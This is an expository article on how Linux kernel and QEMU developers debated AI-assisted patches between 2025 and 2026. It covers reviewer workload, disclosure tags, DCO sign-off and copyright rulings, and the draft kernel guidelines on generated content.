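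Levin's hash table patch was the one concrete example that everybody knew, and it only partly supports the claim. A person could easily have dropped the `__read_mostly` marker too, and Rostedt was misled because he trusted Levin, not because the mistake was of an unfamiliar kind.

The LLM had also written the changelog, and nothing in it alerted Rostedt to the problem. In a May 2026 reply to Bonzini, the QEMU developer Peter Maydell wrote that code has to compile and pass tests, but only human readers check documentation and comments. These ought to record what the developers intended, and an LLM that writes them from the code can record only what the code does. The same applies to changelogs. A reviewer can compare a changelog that describes the intention with the code and notice where they differ. If an LLM writes one from the other, they will tend to agree even when both are wrong.

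Michael Tsirkin, another QEMU developer, replied that AI was a great help to people who do not write English well. Levin had said the same about changelogs in 2025. Their view is compatible with the one Tsirkin was answering if the developer first writes down the purpose of the change and then uses the LLM to improve the wording.

Levin replied more broadly by asking why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. Roughly 20% of the commits (changes recorded in the kernel's source) in a release cycle were already fixes, which would be about 2,600 of the 13,000 changes in a typical release. The figure shows that careful people, with careful reviewers, put a lot of bugs into the kernel. But it counts repairs, some of them to very old code, so it doesn't measure the error rate of new patches. It also cannot show that LLMs do no worse. Even if LLMs made mistakes as often as people,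 twice as many patches would mean twice as many mistakes, and reviewers would have half as long to check each patch.

### Correcting a newcomer and correcting a model

Maintainers often spend longer explaining what is wrong with a newcomer's patch than they would spend writing it themselves. They do this partly because the newcomer's next patch should be better, and partly because some newcomers become maintainers. Bennée said QEMU sustains its community this way, with people coming to fix one annoyance and a few staying to take on bigger jobs.

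In the comments on Corbet's article in August 2025, a reader called khim argued that coworkers can learn but "You can not teach LLM anything", short of training a new model. Contributors should therefore, in khim's view, correct an LLM's recurring faults themselves before maintainers see them. wtarreau expected little difference between AI assistants and coworkers within five to ten years, because assistants would gain something like long-term memory. khim thought it would take 10 to 20 years or more. Another reader, anselm, thought LLMs were probably a side branch on the way to real AI.

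Those forecasts reflected the tools available at the time. When Bonzini proposed relaxing QEMU's ban nine months later, he wrote that the ban had been easy to keep while LLM output was "rarely usable on its own", and that the tools had since improved. Even in 2025, a maintainer tired of correcting a fault could have partly addressed the problem by adding a line about it to the instruction files that Levin proposed. The model would not have learned anything, but it might have stopped repeating the mistake.

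The part of the argument about what contributors learn has held up better. If a contributor passes a reviewer's correction to an assistant and posts the new version, the patch may improve while the contributor learns nothing. A developer called jani, replying to Corbet's post in 2026, had seen trivial patches with an Assisted-by tag and wondered why the senders had not done the work themselves and "learned something in the process". Better models make this lack of learning more likely, since they leave the contributor less to work out.

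### Whether a ban could work

Cook opposed any ban on AI-written patches, the obvious remedy if the quality argument is right, as "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". A maintainer sees only the finished patch and cannot prove how someone wrote it. Brown, another kernel developer, expected people to use the tools without saying so, whatever the rules said. He thought the project would do better to encourage honesty, so that reviewers could take AI use into account. Torvalds made a related point in January 2026, when he told Stoakes that the people who send slop would not label it.

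Kernel developers have other rules that they cannot fully enforce. Nobody checks the claim behind a Signed-off-by line, and the project still finds it useful. A ban on AI-assisted code would likewise stop the people who follow rules. But those people probably also test their patches and answer questions, so the project might lose the better AI-assisted patches and keep receiving the worse ones.

Brown's alternative also has a weakness. As jani pointed out, if maintainers treat a patch more harshly because its author admitted to using AI, authors will stop admitting it. The harsher treatment would then fall on contributors who were honest. wtarreau had wanted disclosure partly to allow such treatment, so that reviewers could ignore patches that looked like junk and spend less time explaining faults to people who would not understand.

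Someone who replied to Corbet, apparently from the memory management side, wrote that it was hard to call out AI use even when it seemed obvious, because the sender might deny it and nobody wanted a "witch trial". Others suggested rules that wouldn't require maintainers to decide whether the sender had used AI. Maintainers could accept large changes only from people with a record of smaller ones, or leave a suspicious submission unanswered for a while to see whether the sender came back. These rules address the shortage of reviewers' time and the sender's commitment, but they also make it harder for a capable newcomer to start with a large change.

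Linux Magazine's *NEWS* (2026) reports that one part of the kernel, the staging area, has since banned AI-generated patches. Staging holds drivers that are not yet good enough for the rest of the kernel, and many newcomers send their first patches there. The argument about teaching is strongest for staging, because a trivial cleanup there helps the person who learns by making it more than it helps the kernel.

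### QEMU's ban and its replacement

During the 2025 debate, Hildenbrand pointed to QEMU as a project that had rejected AI-assisted code. The comparison was natural because QEMU works closely with the kernel's support for virtual machines and uses the same sign-off and Developer Certificate of Origin.

QEMU's *Code provenance*, the document that contained the ban, told contributors not to use AI content generators for patches. The project would decline any contribution that it knew or suspected was made with one. People could still use AI to research a programming interface, analyze code or look for bugs, as long as none of the output went into the patch. Coccinelle remained acceptable because it changes existing code by fixed rules.

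The stated reasons for the ban were legal, as QEMU did not see how a contributor could certify the origin of an LLM's output. The document did not mention bad code or tired reviewers, so it was not an example of a project banning AI code on grounds of quality. QEMU introduced the ban in 2025 as a policy for the present, reasoning in the commit that it was best to "start strict and safe, then relax". In a later change to *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini explained how contributors could ask for an exception. They had to describe what they wanted to use AI for and persuade the project that they could honestly sign off on the result.

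The workload argument came in when QEMU began to relax the ban. In May 2026, in a reply to QEMU's *code-provenance* patch (2026), which proposed some exceptions, Bennée warned that opening the door meant preparing for "a potential avalanche of slop". He wanted the rules to be clearer first about the responsibility of the person who signed off. Bonzini's proposal, four days after that patch, allowed AI output in four kinds of work:

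- mechanical changes, although contributors should use a tool that follows fixed rules if they can
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and comments, with close human checking
- tests, if the contributor confirms that each one really exercises the intended behaviour

Anyone with a larger AI-generated change had to ask the maintainer first, and the maintainer did not have to accept it. Bonzini argued that these limits would keep the amount of review manageable, and that QEMU could easily remove this kind of code if a copyright problem came to light.

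Maydell noticed that the two reasons lead to different rules. If the concern is a maintainer's workload, it makes sense to let each maintainer decide how much to take on. If the concern is that the project may have to remove tainted code, the limit should apply to everyone, because one maintainer's willingness to review the code does not reduce that risk. By the same reasoning, complaints about kernel reviewers' time support Stoakes's demand that maintainers opt in, but they do not justify forbidding AI-written patches to a maintainer who wants them.

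The proposal also included a new line for the changelog, for example:

```
AI-used-for: code (refactoring)
```

Unlike Assisted-by, QEMU's line omits the tool's name and states what the contributor used the tool for. Bonzini thought this would give reviewers more useful information. Williams had also doubted that a model's name would be enough.

QEMU replaced its ban with limited acceptance in December 2026, as OpenNET reported in *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors may now submit smaller pieces of AI-generated code if they mark the code with "AI-used-for:" and take responsibility for it. The project has postponed a decision on large changes because its developers disagree about them.

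QEMU now accepts some AI-generated code, but its new rules forbid contributors to send maintainers AI-generated messages, replies or descriptions. Only a person may file a bug report, open a merge request or write to the mailing list. AI may correct the grammar in what a person has written, and people may quote the output of automated bug-finding tools. The requirement that a person answer questions addresses Hildenbrand's fear in 2025 that he would end up questioning a chatbot through a go-between.

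### Volume and defects in 2026

By 2026 maintainers were receiving more AI-assisted work. Corbet wrote that the number of LLM-generated patches in his inbox was rising and that he was beginning to feel the stress people had long predicted. Some of the patches were useful. Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in one kernel release, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small checked programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. A bug report with a good fix is much less work for a maintainer than one without. At QEMU, Bennée also asked for fixes with reports, because a problem is often clearer from a patch than from pages of text.

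A Linux Foundation survey of open source as a whole, which Red Hat paid for, estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests (the equivalent of emailed patches on sites such as GitHub) may be AI slop (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI Slop*). Only 35% of projects had a formal policy that permitted AI contributions. The 25% estimate may not fit the kernel, where contributors have to prepare patches for email and find the right maintainer. At QEMU, one account filed 120 seemingly valid bug reports within a few minutes. Bennée added that slop had become harder to recognize as the reports grew more plausible, which also makes any estimate of how common it is less certain.

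None of this measures how often AI-assisted kernel patches introduce bugs compared with other patches, so there is still no such evidence for either the claim that AI code is worse or Levin's suggestion that it need not be. The kernel's records would allow a rough comparison. Developers who fix a bug often add a "Fixes:" line that identifies the change that caused it, so a researcher could count how many AI-assisted changes later needed a fix and compare them with similar changes made without AI.

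The comparison would depend on knowing which patches involved AI, and Corbet had seen many contributors leave out the Assisted-by tag, often because they did not know about it. Some bugs take years to surface. The count would also leave out rejected patches, which never enter the code's history, though much of the work that Hildenbrand and Stoakes complained about goes into reviewing them.

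## The objections about copyright and the right to submit

A patch without bugs can still contain code that belongs to someone else. Reviewers can often find a mistake by reading the code, but they usually can't tell where it came from. Rostedt said AI raised questions that maintainers could not answer, such as "Is it really legal?" (reprinted in LWN, 2025).

Developers often ran several legal questions together:

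- Could a model's output copy code that someone else owns?
- Can a person truthfully sign the DCO for code that a model wrote?
- Can anyone hold copyright in code that has no human author?

Authorship matters because of the kernel's license, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). It lets anyone copy and change the code, but a company that distributes the kernel must provide the source code on the same terms. The copyright holders can sue a company that refuses.

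If a model reproduces a page of a company's private driver, the company owns that code and can object to its inclusion in the kernel. If the model writes something new, perhaps nobody owns it, in which case nobody would be able to object to its inclusion or use it to enforce the GPL.

### The Linux Foundation's guidance

The kernel had no AI rules of its own in July 2025, so Levin argued that it was already following the Linux Foundation's. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* accepts code written wholly or partly with AI and says that projects should review it like any other code. It asks contributors to do two things:

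- Make sure that the tool's terms of use do not restrict its output in ways that conflict with the project's license.
- If the output includes other people's copyrighted material, confirm that they have permission to use, change and contribute it, for example under an open source license. They should also credit the owner and pass on the license terms.

Anyone can read a tool's terms of use, but checking its output for copied material is harder because the contributor first has to notice it. The guidance mentions that some tools can hold back output that resembles other people's code, or flag it and show its license. These features can miss copied material they don't recognize, and the guidance does not require contributors to use them.

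Michal Hocko, who works on memory management, asked how maintainers were supposed to know whether a patch met the conditions in this "quite vague" guidance. According to Corbet, Levin answered that this was what the Signed-off-by line was for. Contributors need to be sure that a patch is legitimate before they sign it.

Corbet pointed out that contributors are probably no better than maintainers at judging the copyright status of LLM output. Levin's answer establishes who is responsible, but not how that person can find out whether the code is a copy.

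Levin also counted on the foundation's lawyers. When QEMU's developers introduced their ban, they warned that AI vendors have a conflict of interest in claiming that licensing is not a problem. Levin thought the ban was a smart choice for a project without lawyers. He wrote that the kernel had the Linux Foundation for such questions, and that he would "like to think" the foundation had no conflict of interest. Others might disagree, because its members include Microsoft and other companies that sell AI coding tools. The guidance does not state whether LLM output infringes copyright.

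### Code copied from training data

LLMs can memorize passages from their training data and repeat them. In a lawsuit against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, programmers gave examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their code, according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026).

Nobody has measured how often this copying happens in kernel patches. In May 2026 an open source contributor from outside the project sent the main kernel mailing list a collection of evidence about it, *Concerns about AI code in the kernel* (Ellie, 2026). The message cited one study as suggesting that at least 2–5% of model output is plagiarized even when nobody tries to provoke it, and another that found larger models memorize more. Most of the evidence concerned prose, so it does not give a rate for kernel code.

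Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics drivers, argued that any code an LLM copied into the kernel would probably come from the kernel itself. This is plausible because much kernel code calls functions that exist nowhere else, so a model writing a new driver would mostly have other kernel drivers to imitate. The copied code would usually already have the right license.

Airlie's argument does not apply to all kernel code. Much of the graphics code he maintains is under the permissive MIT license, which lets other operating systems share it. If an LLM copied GPL code from elsewhere in the kernel into one of those files, the file's license would be wrong. The argument is also weaker for general-purpose code, such as a compression routine, because a model may have been trained on many versions under many licenses.

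In a follow-up, *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*, Ellie (2026) accepted that asking an LLM to rewrite existing code is probably the request least likely to make it copy from elsewhere. But she thought copying could still happen occasionally, and noted that the kernel's rules did not limit AI to rewriting.

### A court ruling years after the merge

Rostedt worried that the kernel might accept AI-written code for years before a court ruled that it infringed someone's copyright. By then other developers would have built on the code, so removing it could mean rewriting their work too. Ts'o replied that human-written code poses the same risk, since a developer can copy code from an employer, sign off on it and get caught years later. Kosina answered that AI changes the scale of the problem.

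Which of them is right depends on what the court decides. If it finds that one function is a copy, developers can replace that function, whether a person or a model wrote it. If it decides that everything a model produces derives from its training data, they may have to reconsider patches in every subsystem at once. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in test versions of Linux 7.3, or roughly 1,850, had an Assisted-by tag. That count excludes AI-assisted patches submitted without the tag.

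In November 2025 Rostedt asked who would be liable if an AI tool inserted someone else's code almost word for word. He compared this to a developer pasting in proprietary code without knowing that it was forbidden. He would be happy to accept AI code from people who understood it if lawyers said that the submitter, not the maintainer, was responsible. Until then, he could see why maintainers were nervous. He also wondered whether disclosure might make their position worse, since someone could argue that the maintainer had known the code came from a questionable AI.

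James Bottomley, another longtime kernel developer, replied that by signing off, developers state only that they followed the DCO. Maintainers who pass on an unchanged patch usually rely on clause (c), under which they state that someone else certified it. He thought that people who signed in good faith would probably not have to pay for a copyright violation. They would still have acted in good faith if a court later ruled against AI output, although the project might have to remove the code. He added that this was probably why patches should name the AI that helped with them. Developers can already use sign-offs to find and remove the work of someone who has done wrong.

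Bottomley gave an example from the SCO dispute. SCO eventually pointed to ten lines that it said an engineer at the computer maker SGI had copied from its version of Unix. It went after IBM, the distributor with the most money, and never made a case against the engineer. This may reassure individual developers, but it is less reassuring for the companies that distribute Linux.

Rostedt had some reason to worry about what disclosure would show, because in the United States knowing about an infringement can increase the damages. But a person can also infringe copyright without knowing it, so copied code infringes whether or not the maintainer knows that an AI wrote it.

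### Court rulings on copied output

Bottomley wrote on November 10, 2025, that no court had yet found AI output to infringe copyright. The next day a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics by storing them in its models and by reproducing them for users. Ellie cited the case as a sign that the law was not settled. The ruling concerned well-known lyrics, though, and did not find that all AI output derives from the training data.

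That December a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against OpenAI about AI output, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). The plaintiffs still have to prove infringement.

In July 2026 another New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers from his work. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. Substantial similarity is the ordinary test for copying, and it compares particular works. If courts apply it to code, a copyright owner will have to show that a specific patch resembles specific code they own. The project would then be more likely to have to remove code in isolated cases, as Ts'o suggested, than to face one ruling against everything a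 model had written.

The American ruling closest to kernel development is *Doe v. GitHub*, which the Ninth Circuit issued on September 16, 2026. The programmers who sued had published their code under open source licenses, many of which require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice. They argued that Copilot left these out and so violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering them.

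The judges agreed that the programmers faced enough risk of harm to sue, but rejected the claim. In their view, Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, wrote that the court had refused to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

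The ruling does not give kernel contributors permission to submit copied code. Only the DMCA claim and two breach-of-contract claims remained by then, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether near-identical output is ordinary copyright infringement. The ruling also dealt with the companies that provide the tool, not with developers who submit its output to other projects.

### Which clause of the DCO fits

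Even if the code is not a copy, the contributor must be able to sign for it. A reader called cyphar argued in a comment on LWN (2025) that no clause of the DCO fits code from an LLM. If so, a sign-off is invalid whatever the courts decide about copyright. According to another LWN comment, the clauses don't fit because the signer did not write the code, doesn't know what earlier work it came from, and cannot get a certification from the LLM.

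The clauses give different results:

| Clause | What the signer has to say | Does it fit LLM-written code? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | I created this, wholly or partly, and have the right to submit it | Yes, if the signer wrote or reworked part of it and has that right; unclear if the signer only requested and checked it |
| (b) | This builds on work that, as far as I know, has a suitable license, and I may submit it with changes | It covers existing kernel code that the patch modifies, but does not settle the status of any training data in the output |
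| (c) | A person who certified it gave it to me, and I have not changed it | No, because an LLM is not a person and cannot certify anything |

Cyphar was right about clause (c) but too quick to dismiss clause (a). Clause (a) requires only that the signer created the contribution "in whole or in part", and a developer who rewrites half of an LLM's code has done that. Levin's hash table patch is a harder case, because he chose the task and checked the result but wrote none of the code. The DCO does not define "created", so someone could argue that he created the patch or that he didn't.

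Clause (a) also requires the signer to have the right to submit the code. Unlike clause (b), it does not add "to the best of my knowledge". Someone who signs under clause (a) therefore makes a firm statement about code whose origin they may be unable to trace. The April 2026 rules forbade AI tools to sign, so a human has to make this statement, but the rules did not specify which clause the human should rely on.

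During the November 2025 discussion, H. Peter Anvin, who helps maintain the kernel's code for Intel and AMD processors, gave copyright as the main reason for treating AI differently. Torvalds disagreed, arguing that copyright is an issue for all code and that people don't document every source in their heads either. He noted that the kernel already contained several million lines of AMD graphics definitions that a program must have generated from descriptions of the hardware. The project had not asked for the program or its source, only for the usual sign-off.

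The AMD example shows that the DCO can work for code that nobody typed. But AMD knew what had gone into its generator and could give permission to use the result. A developer who uses an LLM usually does not know what was in the training data and has no authority over it. Torvalds's comparison with human memory is closer to the LLM case, because programmers can also unknowingly reproduce code they once read.

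Other projects have had to interpret the same kind of sign-off. QEMU and the Linux Foundation both asked whether a contributor could honestly sign the DCO. RedMonk, a software industry analysis firm, found that the DCO was becoming the main legal mechanism in open source AI policies, but that most policies put reviewers' workload and code quality ahead of legal concerns.

Ellie thought a ban would still be useful, even if nobody could enforce it. She argued that the kernel project already forbids copying proprietary code by hand, though it cannot reliably detect it. A ban on AI-written code, in her view, would at least shift responsibility from the project to the person who broke the rule. But under Levin's reading of the sign-off, contributors are already responsible for copied code. A ban would also make them responsible for using the tool at all, even if the code was new.

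### Code without a human author

New code from an LLM raises the opposite problem, because in the United States only a human can be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture that his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*).

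Thaler's case was about a work made by a machine alone, but most kernel patches also involve a person. The fullest official guidance on work that combines the two is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which distinguishes AI that helps a person express something from AI that replaces human creativity. The law firm Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material* quotes the report's conclusion that assistive uses "do not limit copyright protection", while uses in which the system makes "expressive choices" need further analysis.

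The report gives finding errors in software as an example of assistance. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* (2025), another law firm's summary, protection depends on how a person uses the tool and whether the result contains that person's expression. Even a complex prompt is not enough on its own. But people who give the system their own work keep the copyright in any part of it that remains recognizable in the output.

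If an LLM finds a bug and a developer writes the fix, the LLM's help does not weaken the developer's claim to copyright. If an LLM writes a whole function from a short request, the new text probably has no copyright protection. Many patches fall between these two cases. Courts also do not have to follow the Copyright Office's report. Some tiny fixes may have no protection even when a person writes them, because there is only one sensible way to make the change.

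None of this prevents maintainers from accepting the code. The DCO requires signers to certify that they have the right to submit a contribution, not that anyone owns its copyright. Bottomley considered AI output equivalent to public domain material, which anyone may use, as long as it does not derive from someone's work. OpenInfra's *AI policy*, written for a group of open source cloud computing projects, states that public domain code is compatible with every open source license.

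Readers of LWN had argued about what this meant for the GPL in August 2025. One reader, rds, warned (LWN, 2025) that using LLMs could destroy the license of any code they touched. Wol (2025), in *Generative-AI guidance from the Linux Foundation*, replied that an LLM adds no copyright of its own, but its output may contain copyrighted material from its training data. That is a good reason not to assume that all AI output is free to use. But rds's warning went too far, because adding a few unprotected lines to a file does not cancel the copyright in the rest.

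### Whether unlabelled AI code weakens the GPL

The argument returned in October 2026, when maintainers decided to stop requiring the Assisted-by tag. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) claimed that companies could now escape the GPL. It argued that AI-generated code has no US copyright, and that the Copyright Office requires applicants to identify the AI-generated parts of a work. If nobody can identify those parts of Linux, the post argued, nobody can claim copyright in it or enforce its license.

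The disclosure requirement applies to people who register a copyright, but the copyright exists as soon as a person writes the code. Registration still matters because the owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing. However, the passage LPAR quotes tells applicants to claim the parts that humans wrote, so a developer who wrote a driver in 2010 can claim it without identifying every AI-generated line elsewhere in the kernel.

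A company distributing a closed version of Linux would also have to copy a great deal of code that people wrote before LLMs existed. To avoid the GPL by LPAR's route, it would have to replace all of that code and keep only the unprotected AI output. It might be able to take a single LLM-written driver, but a driver is of little use without the kernel around it.

LPAR also quotes a report that kernel developers had "some concern about companies maintaining private kernels with LLM help", and concludes that the developers understood the danger to the GPL. But a company can keep a private kernel without defeating the GPL, which has always required companies to provide the source for their modified kernels only when they distribute them.

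The argument is stronger for new code whose authorship is in dispute. The kernel developer Christoph Hellwig sued the software company VMware in Germany over the GPL and lost after the court found that he had not shown clearly enough which code was his. If AI writes more of the kernel, defendants may also ask which lines a developer wrote without it. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are already documenting their engineers' contributions to their own products because they are unsure whether copyright protects AI-written code.

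The Assisted-by tag would have been weak evidence in such a case. It applied to a whole patch and did not show which lines the AI had written or how much the developer had changed them. A missing tag also proved little, since many contributors left it out.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GPL, is more cautious than LPAR about the legal effect of AI. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* warns developers not to assume that LLMs "ruin copyleft". Copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, require people to share their changes on the same terms. The recommendations also say that a patch an LLM makes for a copyleft project has to use that project's license, because of both copyright and the license's contractual terms.

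Even so, the Conservancy wants more disclosure than the kernel ever required. It asks contributors to record the tool, its version and a short description of how it helped in the commit log, in machine-readable form. It also asks them to keep their prompts and notes, which, together with the drafts, could help developers show what they had written themselves.

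## October and November 2025: the draft guidelines for all tools

The Technical Advisory Board wrote guidelines on disclosure and did not try to settle the copyright questions. Dave Hansen, a developer at Intel, sent the guidelines to the main kernel mailing list on October 27, 2025. In his *Documentation* patch (2025), Hansen said that all the board's members had worked on the text and that he had only formatted it and written the changelog.

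The document was 92 lines long and covered all kinds of tools. It grew out of the meeting at which Rostedt told the board about Levin's hash table patch.

### What contributors should disclose

The guidelines apply when a tool, and not one of the people who signed off on a patch, created a "meaningful amount" of its content. The board explained this phrase with examples and did not set a number of lines. Contributors do not have to mention a tool that:

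- corrects spelling or grammar
- completes names, standard passages or obvious patterns as they type
- makes purely mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable
- reformats code

They should mention a tool that:

- suggested a fix, such as checkpatch with its "--fix" option
- changed the code by following a Coccinelle rule
- wrote a new function, for example one that sorts a list
- wrote a file that a person then cleaned up by hand
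- wrote the changelog, or translated it from another language
- found the problem that the patch fixes

Levin's hash table patch would have qualified on two counts, because an LLM wrote both the code and the changelog. His "cargo clippy" example is harder to classify. The program suggested the fix, which belongs on the second list, but the fix was also a trivial change to an existing line, which the draft exempted. Bagas Sanjaya, another developer, asked whether correcting checkpatch's warnings by hand was exempt too, and added, "Confused..." In that case a person writes the code but a tool finds the problem, so the last item on the second list seems to apply. The draft called for disclosure in doubtful cases.

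Under the draft, a contributor who had used such a tool was expected to name it, give the input and identify the affected parts of the patch. If most of the code came from one or a few prompts, the contributor was to include them in the changelog. For a longer session, a summary was enough. Gilbert had asked for prompts in July. In November, Tony Luck shared Levin's doubt that anyone could reproduce the results from them. Luck thought a prompt might still help, but less than a script.

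The draft called for openness "in cover letters and changelogs" but did not propose a tag. It specified the changelog only for the prompts and for any tool that had found the problem. A contributor could put everything else in a cover letter, outside the permanent record, and still follow the guidelines.

### What maintainers could do with the patch

On copyright, the draft told contributors to read the DCO and called its rules simple. It noted that these rules had already covered many contributions made with tools, but did not explain which clause applies to code from an LLM.

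It then left the decision to each maintainer, who could:

- treat the patch like any other
- reject it outright
- review it with extra scrutiny
- suggest a better prompt instead of particular changes to the code
- ask for something extra, such as an account of how the model was trained
- ask the contributor to explain the patch in more detail, to make sure they understood it

Few contributors could say much about how a commercial model was trained, so a maintainer who insisted on those details would in practice refuse most AI-written patches. The suggestion about prompts treats the contributor as the LLM's operator, which is close to what Hildenbrand had feared in the summer.

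### Why the board said there were no new rules

Hansen wrote in the changelog that the document contained "fundamentally no new or unique rules" and only clarified what developers had long expected of each other. As evidence, he cited the kernel's guidelines for academic researchers, under which researchers were already expected to disclose the tools they used to find faults.

On November 10, Rostedt explained more fully that the board had wanted to solve the problem of transparency first, without deciding whether the kernel should accept AI-written code. Any new rules would need a decision at the Maintainers Summit. Until then, he wrote, maintainers uncomfortable with code created entirely by AI could still refuse it.

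This approach suited a board that cannot compel anyone, but the claim that nothing was new was only partly true. Developers did often mention Coccinelle or paste in their scripts. But Ryabitsev had pointed out in July that the kernel accepted plenty of generated material and had never required a label for it. The draft now expected contributors to mention that an AI had translated a changelog. Still, it was closer to new advice than to new rules, because it imposed no penalty and introduced its list of details as ways to "be more transparent".

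### The complaint that the community had been left out

The first comments came from board members. Corbet thought the policy matched the earlier discussions, but noticed that Hansen had forgotten to add the file to the documentation's index. He also questioned the examples, which named ChatGPT and Gemini. Levin agreed that the kernel's documentation should not mention proprietary brands, but he wanted contributors to name the tools they had used.

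Hansen posted version 2 of his *Documentation* patch on November 5, 2025. It replaced the brand names with "chatbot" and "LLM" and renamed the file from development-tools.rst to generated-content.rst. Five board members then offered Reviewed-by tags, but they had helped write the document, so their tags were weak evidence of what other maintainers would think of it.

Most of those maintainers had not seen the draft. Babka learned of it on November 9 from a mention on LWN. The next day he forwarded it to the mailing lists for summit discussions and working methods, explaining that "nobody reads lkml today" (lkml is the main kernel mailing list).

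Stoakes replied a few hours later. In July he had asked for a discussion at the summit before anyone merged a policy. Now, a month before the summit, a document that looked finished had appeared, and nobody had told the people who took part in the earlier threads. He wrote that it felt "as if the community were excluded here". On social media, where he posts as ljs, he wrote that certain people seemed to be trying to "force through AI policy without community engagement". He conceded that this might not be what was happening, and he thought most of the document was decent.

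The board members had three answers:

- Hansen said they had mostly finished the text before the summit thread began, and it had then sat on the back burner.
- Corbet said they wanted a starting point for the summit, because starting from scratch in Tokyo was unlikely to get very far.
- Rostedt said they had simply forgotten to notify people, and meant no harm. He thought Hansen should perhaps have labelled the patch a request for comments.

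Stoakes said that such a label would have helped. Without one, the patch looked to him like a decision already made. He had not been invited to the summit and said he did not mind, as long as the community had a say. That week, Thorsten Leemhuis reported in *Linux*, an article for the German technology site heise, that nothing had been decided and that the text would serve as a basis for the summit. Hansen had not mentioned this in the changelog.

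### The tone of the draft

The changelog described the new AI tools as "shiny" and "impressive", and the document included the claim that tools "undoubtedly improve developer productivity". Christian Brauner, who maintains core filesystem code, asked, "Am I reading an advert or kernel documentation". He wrote that people used the tools and the kernel needed a policy, but there was no need to celebrate. Stoakes called the language "strangely gleeful" and thought it would not help with the headlines he feared. Rostedt rather liked "shiny", which he took as slightly sarcastic, but agreed that "impressive" should go.

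Hansen dropped the sentence from the changelog. He explained that he had meant the line about productivity to remind contributors that they might get more done, but the maintainer "just got more patches to review". He replaced that line with a statement that tools "can increase the volume of contributions", which made his intended point and was closer to Stoakes's main concern.

### Torvalds on treating AI as a tool

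Torvalds joined the discussion on November 10 because of a small inconsistency that Pinchart had noticed. The draft exempted mechanical changes such as renaming a variable, yet asked developers to disclose their use of Coccinelle, which they often use for such changes. Hansen answered that what mattered was how a tool was used, so somebody who renamed a variable with Coccinelle had no more need to mention it than somebody who used a text editor's search and replace. Rostedt sided with Pinchart because he had often seen this "simple" kind of change go wrong.

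Torvalds drew a broader conclusion. He wrote that the rule should not "treat AI as anything special at all" and should just talk about tools. Contributors should say that they had used a tool and explain how. He gave the example of a patch made with sed, a decades-old program that edits text according to short commands. It replaced one name with another throughout the affected files:

```
sed -i 's/__ASSEMBLY__/__ASSEMBLER__/'
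```

The changelog for that patch mentioned sed but not the command, because the change was simple. For a more complicated conversion in the graphics drivers, the developers had included the whole script. Torvalds wanted developers to do the same with AI, with the prompt in place of the script. He accepted that AI could make the result "much more subtle" but did not think the issue was new.

Leemhuis took this to mean that Torvalds wanted developers to document simple tools as thoroughly as complex ones. The sed example suggests a looser requirement, since Torvalds was content with a changelog that only named the program. But he did want the tool mentioned, while the draft would have let the contributor leave it out.

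His comparison works well for deciding what to write in a changelog, but a reviewer cannot reproduce a patch from a prompt the way they can from a sed command.

Mike Rapoport, another memory management developer, objected that the older tools transformed existing code, whereas AI "can generate it from scratch en masse". Torvalds replied that this was "a change in degree, not in any fundamentals" and saw no reason for it to alter the basic rules. When Anvin raised copyright, Torvalds rejected that distinction too and complained of an "AI hype-fest". He accepted that AI would change society and make some people a lot of money, but wrote that it was "still just a tool".

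### Whether LLMs need rules of their own

Stoakes had already challenged this comparison in his reply to the draft. Older tools required some understanding from the person who used them, he argued, while an LLM could produce a whole series of patches, explanations included. He wanted the kernel to start with a restrictive document and relax it later, as QEMU had planned to do with its ban. He asked for four things in particular:

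- a firm statement that the kernel would not accept patches the sender did not understand
- a warning against sending too many at once
- explicit permission for maintainers to dismiss a large, unfiltered AI-generated series without a full explanation
- a less enthusiastic tone

Rostedt disagreed with most of this. He considered AI "just a more advanced version of the existing tools" and thought requirements about understanding and volume belonged in a later document. Stoakes had pointed out that the researcher guidelines were much firmer. Rostedt answered that developers had written those after a serious incident, when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches, while the new guidelines dealt with something that only "might" happen.

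Hansen was more willing to compromise. He thought people should understand anything they submitted, whether or not they had used AI, because he had seen developers adapt someone else's old patches and repost them without clearly understanding how they worked. He offered to add a short rule saying so. Stoakes accepted, but noted that LLMs make it much easier for people to submit work they don't understand.

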